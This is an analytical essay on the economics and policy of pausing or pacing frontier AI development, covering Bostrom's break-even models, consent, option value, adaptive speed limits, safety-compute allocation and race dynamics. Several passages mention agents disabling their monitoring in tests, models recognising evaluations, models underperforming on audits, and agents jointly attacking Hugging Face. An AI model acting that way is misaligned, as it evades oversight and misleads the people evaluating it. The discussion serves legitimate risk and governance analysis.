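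Two further results are more favourable to delay. If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, the best plan is to set a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date, much like a moratorium with a checkable exit condition. If ordinary medicine or weaker AI made people live much longer, waiting would do far less harm. Bostrom calculates that if the rate of age-related decline were about to drop by 90%, people could wait 50 years for a safer launch with no more risk of dying than they now face in ten. Medical progress with existing models would therefore strengthen the case for restraint on new ones.

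### The break-even for one more year

A regulator deciding whether to extend a pause only needs to know whether another year of safety work would lower the risk enough.

Let *p* be the present risk of catastrophe, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before a successful launch, and *m*₁ the rate after it. If developers launch now, a person can expect (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ more years. If they wait a year, she gets that year of ordinary life, but has a chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch and losing everything it would have brought. In return, the risk of catastrophe falls by some amount *s*, which is worth *s*/*m*₁ years to her. Waiting pays if

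1 + *s*/*m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁,

or, multiplying through by *m*₁,

*s* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

This is exact for short waits and close enough for a year. With a 20% risk and Bostrom's death rates, *s* must be more than 2.5% × 0.8 − 0.07%, or about 1.9 percentage points a year.

The appendix to Bostrom's paper gives the same condition in another form. There the risk falls at a continuous rate *r*, so *s* is *r* × *p*, and waiting is worthwhile only if *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) is greater than *m*₀ − *m*₁. This condition also explains the eight-month wait in the table. A 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth a year falls by 2.1 points a year at first, just above the break-even rate. After eight months it is falling by slightly less than 2 points a year, which is too slow to justify waiting longer.

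About 0.76% of the world's population dies each year, not 2.5%, based on Bostrom's figure of 62 million annual deaths. With that rate, the break-even at a 20% risk is 0.76% × 0.8 − 0.07%, or about 0.5 percentage points a year.

The two figures differ because Bostrom chose a death rate that would give people an average of 40 more years if it never changed. Real death rates are low in youth and climb steeply in old age, so people can have 40 years left on average even though far fewer than one in 40 will die this year. A constant rate shifts many deaths from decades away to the next few years, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is.

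After this correction, with a death rate of 0.76%, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. That is somewhat too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but even at 1% the wait would be almost nine years. The correction doesn't affect his go/no-go test, which uses life expectancy directly, or his advice about small risks. If the risk started at 5%, launching immediately would still be best.

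The break-even also varies greatly from person to person. Someone in her early eighties with a 5% chance of dying this year would need the AI risk to fall by nearly 4 percentage points to gain from waiting. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07%, would gain from waiting another year even if the AI risk did not fall. Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may keep finding reasons to postpone the launch.

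Some delays are easy to judge whichever death rate one uses. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay in favour of faster AI development, accepts that a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. It rejects a ten-year delay that would cut the risk by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. The first delay lowers the risk by 10 points a year and the second by 0.1, so both judgements fit the formula. The dispute is about delays that would lower the risk at a rate between these two.

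### Who dies, and who agreed to it

Average life expectancy doesn't show how deaths are distributed. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk in his test can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as certain death for 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. A critic on LessWrong, a forum where he posted the paper, objected that almost anyone would find the second option horrifying. The first is arguably worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

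Bostrom replied that he had not meant to call a 97% risk acceptable, only to show that life expectancy would rise. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting a technology advance, even if the numbers match. He describes his claim fairly, but in doing so concedes that a longer average life is not enough to justify the risk. Jones admits a similar weakness in his model, which treats the death of a tenth of humanity and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad, though many people think extinction is worse and would tolerate less risk of it.

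Consent is a more serious problem for the comparison with surgery. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen his life. Building superintelligence would be like operating on eight billion people at once, most of whom nobody has asked. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent first. He does not demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper leaves consent out.

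In the forum discussion, Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that such an analysis is useful no matter who should decide. This answer justifies doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a developer the authority to act on the result.

A majority cannot consent on behalf of the people it outvotes, or on behalf of children, who make up about a quarter of the world's population. Voters also cannot be well informed about a risk that experts put anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. Still, a vote to wait is easier to undo than a vote to launch, because most voters could vote again in five years, while a failed launch would leave nobody to reconsider. That is a good reason to make waiting the default when the public is divided, although those who die during the five years will have lost their chance.

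Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He expects that ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would take for a life of 1,000 years. He hasn't tested this, but he is right that people care about more than the number and quality of their own years.

One LessWrong commenter gave examples such as wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom had already considered family ties and thinks their effects roughly cancel out, because old people may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better.

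Bostrom's answer about families works for the wish that relatives should live longer, but not for the wish that a family, language or culture should carry on. Ordinary deaths, even 62 million a year, leave other people to continue these things, while extinction ends them all. Bostrom agreed that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had set aside.

The commenter who listed those wishes also feared that readers would remember the slogan and forget the assumptions. Bostrom conceded this was plausible, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

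### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. An impersonal view also counts the good of everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom regards the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible view and thinks its consequences are worth working out separately, but he does not claim that it is correct.

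In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had taken the impersonal view and reached almost the opposite conclusion. A civilisation that spread through space might support more than 10²³ lives, so delaying it would waste an enormous number of lives, but losing it would waste far more. He concluded that lowering existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If civilisation could last a billion years, for example, a delay of 10 million years would take up only 1% of that time.

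Häggström recalls an even stronger claim from 2013, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In 2016 he warned against politicians taking that claim literally as a guide to policy, and he now gives the same warning about the 2026 paper. Each calculation counts one group of people, either ignores the other group or makes its interests negligible by comparison, and reaches a conclusion that most people would find extreme.

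An impersonal view does not justify waiting for ever, because something else might destroy civilisation first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background danger against the danger from superintelligence. The reasoning behind the break-even formula still applies if we replace the death rate with *h*, the yearly chance of some other catastrophe. Waiting is worthwhile if the risk from AI falls by more than *h*(1 − *p*) a year. If *h* were 0.1% and *p* were 20%, the risk would have to fall by more than 0.08 percentage points a year.

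Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that developers who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Presumably, a developer who would launch at a 20% risk might use better techniques to launch sooner instead of more safely.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* offers two objections to applying the 2003 argument to AI. First, unlike an asteroid, which might leave the earth lifeless, AI systems that killed everyone might build a civilisation and spread through space. Human extinction would then be a disaster for eight billion people, but civilisation would continue. Second, supporters of delay would have to show that it permanently improves the distant future, instead of only postponing a world that AI controls.

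The second objection has some force, since nobody can predict effects over millions of years. But if a delay prevented human extinction, its effect would be about as lasting as any effect could be. The first objection depends on whether the lives of AI systems would be good, or would count as lives at all. Someone who is only half convinced should still give great weight to the loss of all future people.

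Jones finds that giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk from AI, which seems to favour speed even on an impersonal view. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. These figures again compare having AI now with never having it. If a safer system could give people the same longer lives twenty years later, almost all future generations would lose nothing by the delay.

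Most people probably hold some mixture of the two views. A LessWrong commenter doubted that most people care much about distant generations, and cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked plainly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But even modest concern for later generations would matter, because waiting longer than the best date in Bostrom's model gives up little. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth a year, waiting ten years instead of eight months lowers the life expectancy of people alive today by about 9%, even with his high death rate, and cuts the chance of extinction from about 19% to 7%. Anyone willing to give up a tenth of their own expected future for later generations should prefer the longer wait.

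### The inputs that matter most

The break-even formula puts these disagreements on a single scale. All the figures below are for a present risk of 20%.

| Assumption | Yearly fall in risk that would justify waiting |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's death rate, life expectancy of 1,400 years after the launch | 1.9 percentage points |
| Actual world death rate, life expectancy of 1,400 years | 0.5 |
| Bostrom's death rate, life expectancy of 60 years | 0.3 |
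| Impersonal view, 0.1% yearly chance of another catastrophe | 0.08 |
| Counting lives only, with delay leading to a tenth of all deaths | 0.06 |

The last row assumes, as in the earlier illustration, that a year's delay leads to about 6 million deaths instead of 62 million. Its figure differs from the first row's by a factor of about 30, although both count only people alive today. A regulator's view of what AI can do for medicine may therefore matter as much as her view of future generations.

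The break-even reduction in risk, which is the reduction needed to justify a year's delay, depends very little on the present level of risk. With the actual death rate and a life expectancy of 1,400 years, it is 0.5 percentage points at a 20% risk and 0.6 at 10%. But the present risk limits how much a delay can achieve. At a 10% risk, a year's wait is worthwhile if safety work removes at least about 6% of that risk. At the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, removing all the risk would justify a wait of only about two months.

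## Finding out what the extra time would buy

The break-even rate is how fast the risk would have to fall to justify waiting. The actual rate depends on what people do while they wait. Amodei asks the people who wanted to pause AI in 2023, "what would you do with the extra time?"

He thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers would have had little to study. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He writes that trying to solve alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do cheat and attack, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. The public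 would also have more time to debate how society should use AI.

The Hugging Face incident supports him. Investigators could read how hundreds of agents worked together on an attack, and nobody could have collected such evidence from GPT-4. But he too quickly dismisses what could have been done in 2023. That year's open letter asked for shared safety protocols, and people can write some of those without a powerful model to study, such as a rule requiring the monitoring that OpenAI had left off before the attack.

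Someone could also use his argument at any point to say that it is too early to stop and study, since the models of 2028 will presumably reveal more about superintelligence than today's do. The value of studying today's models depends on whether the lessons will still apply to later ones. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei also states the "year or two" as a belief and offers no calculation for it.

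### What it is worth to keep a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave economists their standard argument for waiting before an irreversible step. Suppose a company wants to build on a wilderness, and nobody knows how much people will value the land in future. If the company waits, it can still build next year, but once it has built, it cannot restore the land. Waiting therefore has the kind of option value that Wesseler and Zilberman considered for Golden Rice, also called quasi-option value. According to the OECD, this value arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

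Suppose an AI system has an 80% chance of being safe. Releasing it would bring a benefit of 100 units if it is safe and a loss of 300 if it is dangerous, so releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20 units. Waiting a year makes both the benefit and the loss a tenth smaller. If a year of study would show whether the system was safe, the government could release it only if it was, and waiting would be worth 0.8 × 90, or 72 units. If the study would show nothing, waiting would be worth 18 units, slightly less than releasing the system now. The option value is the difference between 72 and 18, or 54 units, and it comes entirely from learning whether the system is safe.

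Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. If people can discover a danger only by using a technology, they learn nothing about it by waiting. Amodei's complaint about 2023 was essentially the same.

A year of study is also worthless if a government learns that the system is dangerous but has no power to block it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) therefore recommend building up governments' capacity to regulate AI while avoiding heavy regulation for now, which they think can reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. That is good advice if governments can build the capacity before they need it, which becomes less likely the faster AI advances.

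The prospect of learning more can even be a reason to hold back less today. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, consider a product that may turn out to be toxic, where the damage grows with the total amount people have consumed. If scientists will soon know more, people can wait for the results and then cut back sharply if necessary ("learn then act"), or they can cut back now so that they will have consumed less if the product proves toxic ("act then learn").

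Gollier and his colleagues proved that better information justifies cutting back earlier only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. For a utility function *v*, absolute risk aversion, −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much someone dislikes risk. Prudence, −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much more she saves when her future income becomes less certain. In the kind of utility function Jones used, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At consumption *c*, risk aversion is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*. The condition is then γ + 1 > 2γ, so γ must be below 1.

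Jones's more cautious results used values of 2 and 3. With those values, people who expect science to improve should consume more of the suspect product today, so expecting to know more later does not always favour restraint. But this applies to damage that builds up gradually, where people can still respond to what they learn. An AI catastrophe might leave nobody to respond, which makes it more like building on the wilderness.

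In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) apply similar reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. They find that society should adopt a technology slowly at first, then faster as it learns about the risks. If a more productive technology would also do proportionally more harm if it went wrong, faster growth calls for slower adoption. Companies that do not bear all of the harm will not choose the right pace by themselves. Gans (2024), who also studied the best rate of AI adoption when harms are uncertain, finds that the case for adopting faster is generally stronger if people learn about harms through adoption.

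### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society. The company learns which it is both from scaling up and from the passage of time, and it may know more than the regulator. It tends to take too much risk, because it gains disproportionately if the technology is good or escapes part of the harm if it is bad.

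The regulator could tax the company, impose a permanent cap, or use some other rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule has a better worst case than an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap based on the latest evidence, and the company pays nothing as long as it stays below it. For example, a regulator might let a developer offer a new kind of agent to 10,000 people. If three months passed without a serious incident, she could raise the cap to a million. Otherwise, she could leave it unchanged.

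"Worst case" here concerns the company, whose private information and appetite for risk the regulator does not know. The term has a different meaning in the maximin rule, where it is the worst thing that could happen. A regulator setting a speed limit still weighs good and bad outcomes by their probabilities.

The regulator sets the cap along the path she would choose if she ran the company. If the company has good news and wants to go faster, the cap stops it, and society does as well as the regulator had planned. If the company goes slower than the cap allows, it probably has bad news or expects to learn something important. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, a danger that worries it should worry society too. So its caution never leaves society worse off than the regulator's plan would.

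A second theorem shows that, among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. That is an advantage over a long halt with a fixed end date, which a government may be tempted to abandon when the evidence changes.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is only one company, that it can never scale back down, and that the regulator can see how far it has scaled and enforce the cap perfectly. They also assume that the company never profits from a technology that is bad for society. This last assumption is plausible for loss of control, which would harm the company's own staff, but less so for a product that helps criminals attack other people. A company racing against rivals might also go as fast as the cap allowed despite bad news. The assumption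 about scaling down is too strict for using a model, since OpenAI has withdrawn models from its staff, but about right for a research method that a company has already published.

The theorem gives the form of the limit but leaves open how fast is too fast, who should decide, and how to enforce the answer. In June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 letter had been premature, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal.

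They add that slower scaling can also give people time to make a technology safer. In their extended model, a bad technology turns into a good one at some rate as people develop safeguards. The right speed limit depends on that rate, which nobody knows for AI.

### How slowing down can add danger

If nobody develops safeguards, going slower can make a catastrophe more likely. In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. State hazard is the danger during each month that a model of a given capability exists, because it may act against its developers' intentions at any time. Step hazard is the danger of each gain in capability, because developers do not yet know how a stronger model will behave. If developers take longer to reach the same capability, they spend more months exposed to state hazard and still go through the same steps.

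Let *F* be capability, rising from 0 to 1, *h*(*F*) the state hazard and *k*(*F*) the step hazard at each level, and *t*′(*F*) the time spent per unit of capability. Without any safety progress, the cumulative hazard is

*H* = ∫ *h*(*F*) *t*′(*F*) d*F* + ∫ *k*(*F*) d*F*,

and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Speed appears only in the first integral.

In the following example, state hazard is a constant 0.01 a month and the steps add 0.10 in total.

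| Path | State hazard | Step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.18 | 0.10 | 24% |
| 30 months, no safety progress | 0.30 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 30 months, safety work halves both hazards | 0.15 | 0.05 | 18% |

The extra year raises the risk by nine percentage points if researchers achieve nothing in that time, and lowers it by six if they halve the danger. A proposal for pacing therefore needs to specify what companies would do with the computing power they no longer use to develop stronger models.

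The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) offers four rules for this, from the simplest to the most ambitious.

| Rule | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | Companies may stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | Safety research is hard to tell from other research |
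| Delay before models can help with AI research | Nine months after training | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors must estimate the risk |

To address the problem with safety research, the group would require companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would then spend its own resources on improvements that every competitor could share. In August the group considered the limit on risk the best rule if regulators could carry it out well. By December it thought risk assessments were the wrong way to pace AI development for now, and it favoured caps on the computing power used for AI research.

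### At least seventeen months of safety work

The economist Li Gan (a different person from Gans) turned these rules into a model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). He asks whether a government can promise both to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay no capability by more than 12 months. The 12 months represent the time a rival country would need to catch up.

His scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, because capability rises steeply at the end. One laboratory uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% to research safety, and its total computing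 power doubles every six months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge *S*, which reduces both kinds of danger:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−*S*).

Each time *S* grows by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the danger from the current model and every later one halves. Gan then works out how long the safety research must take.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe would come after an average of 11 days.
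2. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The researchers must therefore make the final model about 57 times safer, which takes 5.8 halvings.
3. If the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety research, one halving would take 2.9 months.
4. The research would therefore take at least 17.2 months, and the laboratory has 30 (18 at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay).

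A laboratory that uses all its computing power for safety research never develops the final model, even though this seems to leave plenty of time. Gan proposes doing only safety research for the first year and then following the original development path. By then the laboratory has four times as much computing power, so development takes 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety research.

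Under this plan the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% assumes that safety research is only 69% as productive as in the main scenario, the lowest productivity at which the plan's promise holds. If the research is as productive as in the main scenario, the chance is 2% under the plan and still 75% at full speed. Gan also shows that no plan can meet both promises if productivity is below 57% of the main scenario's. Between 57% and 69%, he could not determine whether such a plan exists.

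The ceiling alone guarantees much less safety than these results suggest. Thirty months at the maximum permitted danger would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The plan does well because the danger stays far below the ceiling until near the end. A government that wanted to promise a low total risk would do better to cap the total, as Gan acknowledges.

### Why these numbers are not forecasts

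The AI Futures Project gave the figures of 18 months and 75% "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment. The figure for the productivity of safety research is even less certain, because nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan worked backwards from another of the group's examples, in which good regulation lowers the risk from 75% to about 40%. He treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that a month of safety research at its usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later danger. His model starts from a guess that a pause would work, so it can't be used as evidence that one would.

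It still helps show which guess matters most. If the final model were half as dangerous and the ceiling stayed the same, the researchers would need one halving fewer, which saves 2.9 months. If safety research were half as productive, they would need 34.4 months instead of 17.2 and would miss the deadline. Most public argument is about how dangerous AI is, but an error about the productivity of safety research can matter much more when deciding how long a pause should last.

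The productivity of safety research also determines which kind of rule is safer to adopt. A rule that fixes shares of computing power sets the dates in advance, so people face more danger if the research is less productive than expected. A ceiling on risk protects them in that case, but it lengthens the delay. In Gan's scenario, slowing development enough to stay under the ceiling delays it by 12 months at the main productivity value, 25 months at half that value and 52 months at a quarter.

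If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a long delay before models could help with research would raise it by 16.8 points. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points. The first model is not very dangerous to keep, and computing power grows during the pause, so the laboratory later spends less time at the most dangerous levels. This result holds only if step hazard is proportional to speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, catching up after a pause could add risk.

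Gan also has to assume that lessons from early models carry over fully to later ones, and that the danger ends when the final model is complete. If researchers lost half of their knowledge as capability rose, his plan would require productivity of at least about 2.2 times the minimum that any plan needs, instead of 1.2 times. Amodei's argument has the same weak point, because even extensive insight into today's models would be much less useful if the models of 2028 fail in different ways.

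### When to take the time

The AI Futures Project would take most of the extra time late in development, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI systems could help with alignment. For similar reasons, Bostrom advises building quickly and then pausing. Gan's results mostly favour an earlier pause, because knowledge gained early protects more of what follows. In his main scenario, pausing for a year at the start and moving research computing power into safety lowers the risk from 75% to 15%, and starting the pause later does no better.

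| How safety research works | Best month to start a year's pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant productivity, lessons carry over fully | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Productivity triples by the end | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Half of the knowledge is lost by the end | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Productivity triples and half of the knowledge is lost | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

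Waiting noticeably lowers the risk only in the last row, and there by just three points. Waiting too long could do more harm. In the main scenario, a pause of this kind adds danger if it begins after about month 17, because the laboratory is then holding a very dangerous model and few steps remain that the new knowledge could make safer. If these results are roughly right, a government that cannot tell how far development has advanced should prefer pausing too early to pausing too late. The results do not cover a pause years before the scenario begins, such as the one proposed in 2023.

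### Who would give up computing power

Gan's low-risk plan would be hard on customers, who would receive no AI services for the first 30 months. They would lose 13% of the services' value over five years, a percentage that is small only because later services would be so much more valuable.

This plan affects the estimate of lost medical benefits because it would take existing models away from hospitals and drug researchers, who could keep using them under a simple halt to training. Companies would also have no revenue from customers for two and a half years, and Gan's model leaves out how they would pay for their computers.

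If regulators could rule out any productivity below the main value, a plan that takes away fewer services would be enough. The laboratory would do only safety research for 7.5 months, then split its computing power between customers (39%), safety research (40%) and capability research (21%). Customers would lose 4.1% of services over the five years, but about half of those in the first two years, and the risk would be 8%. Better evidence about productivity would therefore be valuable even if it did not make the research any faster.

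A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), compares taking the extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers keeps every capability on schedule. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the laboratory will free when that research finishes. The better source depends on how much of the laboratory's computing power customers could use after that point. If they could use more than 63.5% of it, the extra computing power should come from customers. If they could use less, capability research should contribute too.

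Even without a delay, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, would lower the risk from 75% to 51%. If the risk at full speed were 25%, it would fall to 14%. Customers would lose about two months' worth of services, or roughly 0.4% of the five-year total. They would lose much less per point of risk removed than under the plan with a year's delay, but far more risk would remain. A government could therefore ask for more safety research first and then decide how much extra time to add.

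There is plenty of room for more safety research. Gan cites Anthropic figures suggesting that about 6% of the company's research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. Bengio and other leading researchers have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

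### Two weeks, two years or many

As a small first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment and wants legislation to require longer waits, suggesting 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait by 3.5 to 5 months.

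If Gan's guess about productivity is right and safety research keeps its usual 5% share, a four-week wait would remove about 8% of the later danger, and a wait of 3.5 to 5 months would remove roughly a quarter to a third. If the laboratory devoted everything to safety during the four weeks, it would remove about 20%. Even the short wait might then be worthwhile, but most of the danger would remain.

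Lifland's main objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI systems. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. His disagreement with Amodei is partly about how much risk is tolerable, but much of it is about how productive safety research is. If it is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, a year of delay achieves a great deal. At a quarter of that productivity, just keeping to the ceiling takes more than four years.

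Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but after reading about the 14 days, he put it at 85. He says the driver needs to stop the car. All the danger here is step hazard, since the edge is in a fixed place and a slower driver reaches it later. That is a good argument against slowing down without learning anything. But stopping is completely safe only if a parked car is harmless, and existing AI models are not. The driver can also set off again only if the fog lifts or he finds another way to see the edge.

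It is also uncertain whether there is an emergency. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but think it less clear how much automation will speed up AI progress. If the effect is small, researchers will have more time even without a delay, and a government could wait longer before imposing one. The speed-up that Amodei reports at his own company is evidence against a small effect, but it covers only a few months.

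### Signs that a pause is working

Since nobody can observe the chance of catastrophe directly, a regulator has to measure things that should fall with it. Suppose agents try to disable their monitoring in one of every 1,000 test runs before a pause, and in one of every 4,000 after six months of safety work. The failure rate would have halved twice in six months, close to the fastest pace in Gan's scenario. But the developers might have taught the model to recognise the tests. Outside evaluators would therefore need tests the developers had never seen, and many thousands of runs to measure such rare failures.

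A large improvement in one test may also reveal little about the total danger. OpenAI found it could cut attacks a hundredfold through ChatGPT's instructions and software, which is more than the 57-fold cut that Gan's scenario requires. This does not mean OpenAI had nearly solved alignment, because its result covers one kind of attack by existing models, while Gan's figure covers every route to a loss of control by much stronger ones.

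A better test is whether the work helps with the next model. Before training it, researchers could predict how often it will fail with and without the new safeguards. If the safeguards cut failures fourfold on the old model but hardly at all on the new one, most of the knowledge has not carried over, and a longer pause of the same kind would probably achieve little. Accurate predictions over several models would be good evidence that the researchers understood what they were doing. Those tests would also provide the first real estimates of the productivity that Gan had to guess.

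Auditors can check more easily where the computing power went. If a company still gives about 5% of it to safety during the pause and uses the rest to prepare data for its next training run, the pause will have achieved very little. The same is true if the company's first model after the pause is as capable as it would have been without one. Regulators could check this by measuring capability before and after the pause. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might make their models underperform on such measurements, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this.

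Researchers should also explain the failures they fix. Repairing a network gap was a reasonable use of OpenAI's eleven-day pause, but in a pause of a year or two, researchers would have to answer harder questions, such as why agents look for such gaps and whether training can reliably stop them. If nobody could answer these questions by the end, a government would have to decide whether the researchers had been slow, had lacked the right models to study, or had shown that the problem was harder than they thought. Only the last would be a strong reason to extend the pause. If they had lacked the right models, they would learn little by waiting longer, and the government might do better to allow a small, closely watched step forward.

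## Checking whether restraint would hold

A year of safety work does little good if a rival spends the same year building the dangerous model. A developer that is ahead can still use part of its lead for safety work without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". But the lead may last only a few months, and a longer delay requires rivals to hold back too. Any developer can also drop out of the race on its own and publish safety research, though the companies that keep racing would still be dangerous.

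### When waiting is wrong for one country alone

Carlsmith imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. One country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To turn these odds into payoffs, suppose the rival sees things the same way, and each country values a world it leads at 100, a shared world at 60, a world its rival leads at 20 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to be first.

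| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 54 each | 8 for you, 50 for the rival |
| **You rush** | 50 for you, 8 for the rival | 29 each |

Both countries do best if both wait. But a country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, because it would then get 29 instead of 8. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If each country assumes that the other will cheat, both will rush, and each will think it was right.

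A prisoner's dilemma is worse, because each country then does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. The example becomes one if the risk from rushing alone is below 46%, and many researchers' estimates are far below that. Suppose the risk is 10% if one country rushes alone and 2% if both wait. Mutual waiting is then stable only if each country values a shared world at more than about 92% of a world it leads (0.90/0.98). An AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, as Carlsmith says, but it may well be one at moderate estimates of the danger. He adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless, and may not want a mutual slowdown.

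### Cutting safety to stay ahead

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

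Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and one leads by Δ. The follower could win by setting its safety just below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore hold back only if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, so the safest the leader can afford to be is

*s* = Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

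Adding teams to a race can increase the danger. Telling the teams about one another's abilities can also increase it, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to take less care over safety. Inspections may therefore make a race less dangerous by confirming that nobody is cheating, but may have the opposite effect if they reveal that the teams are nearly level.

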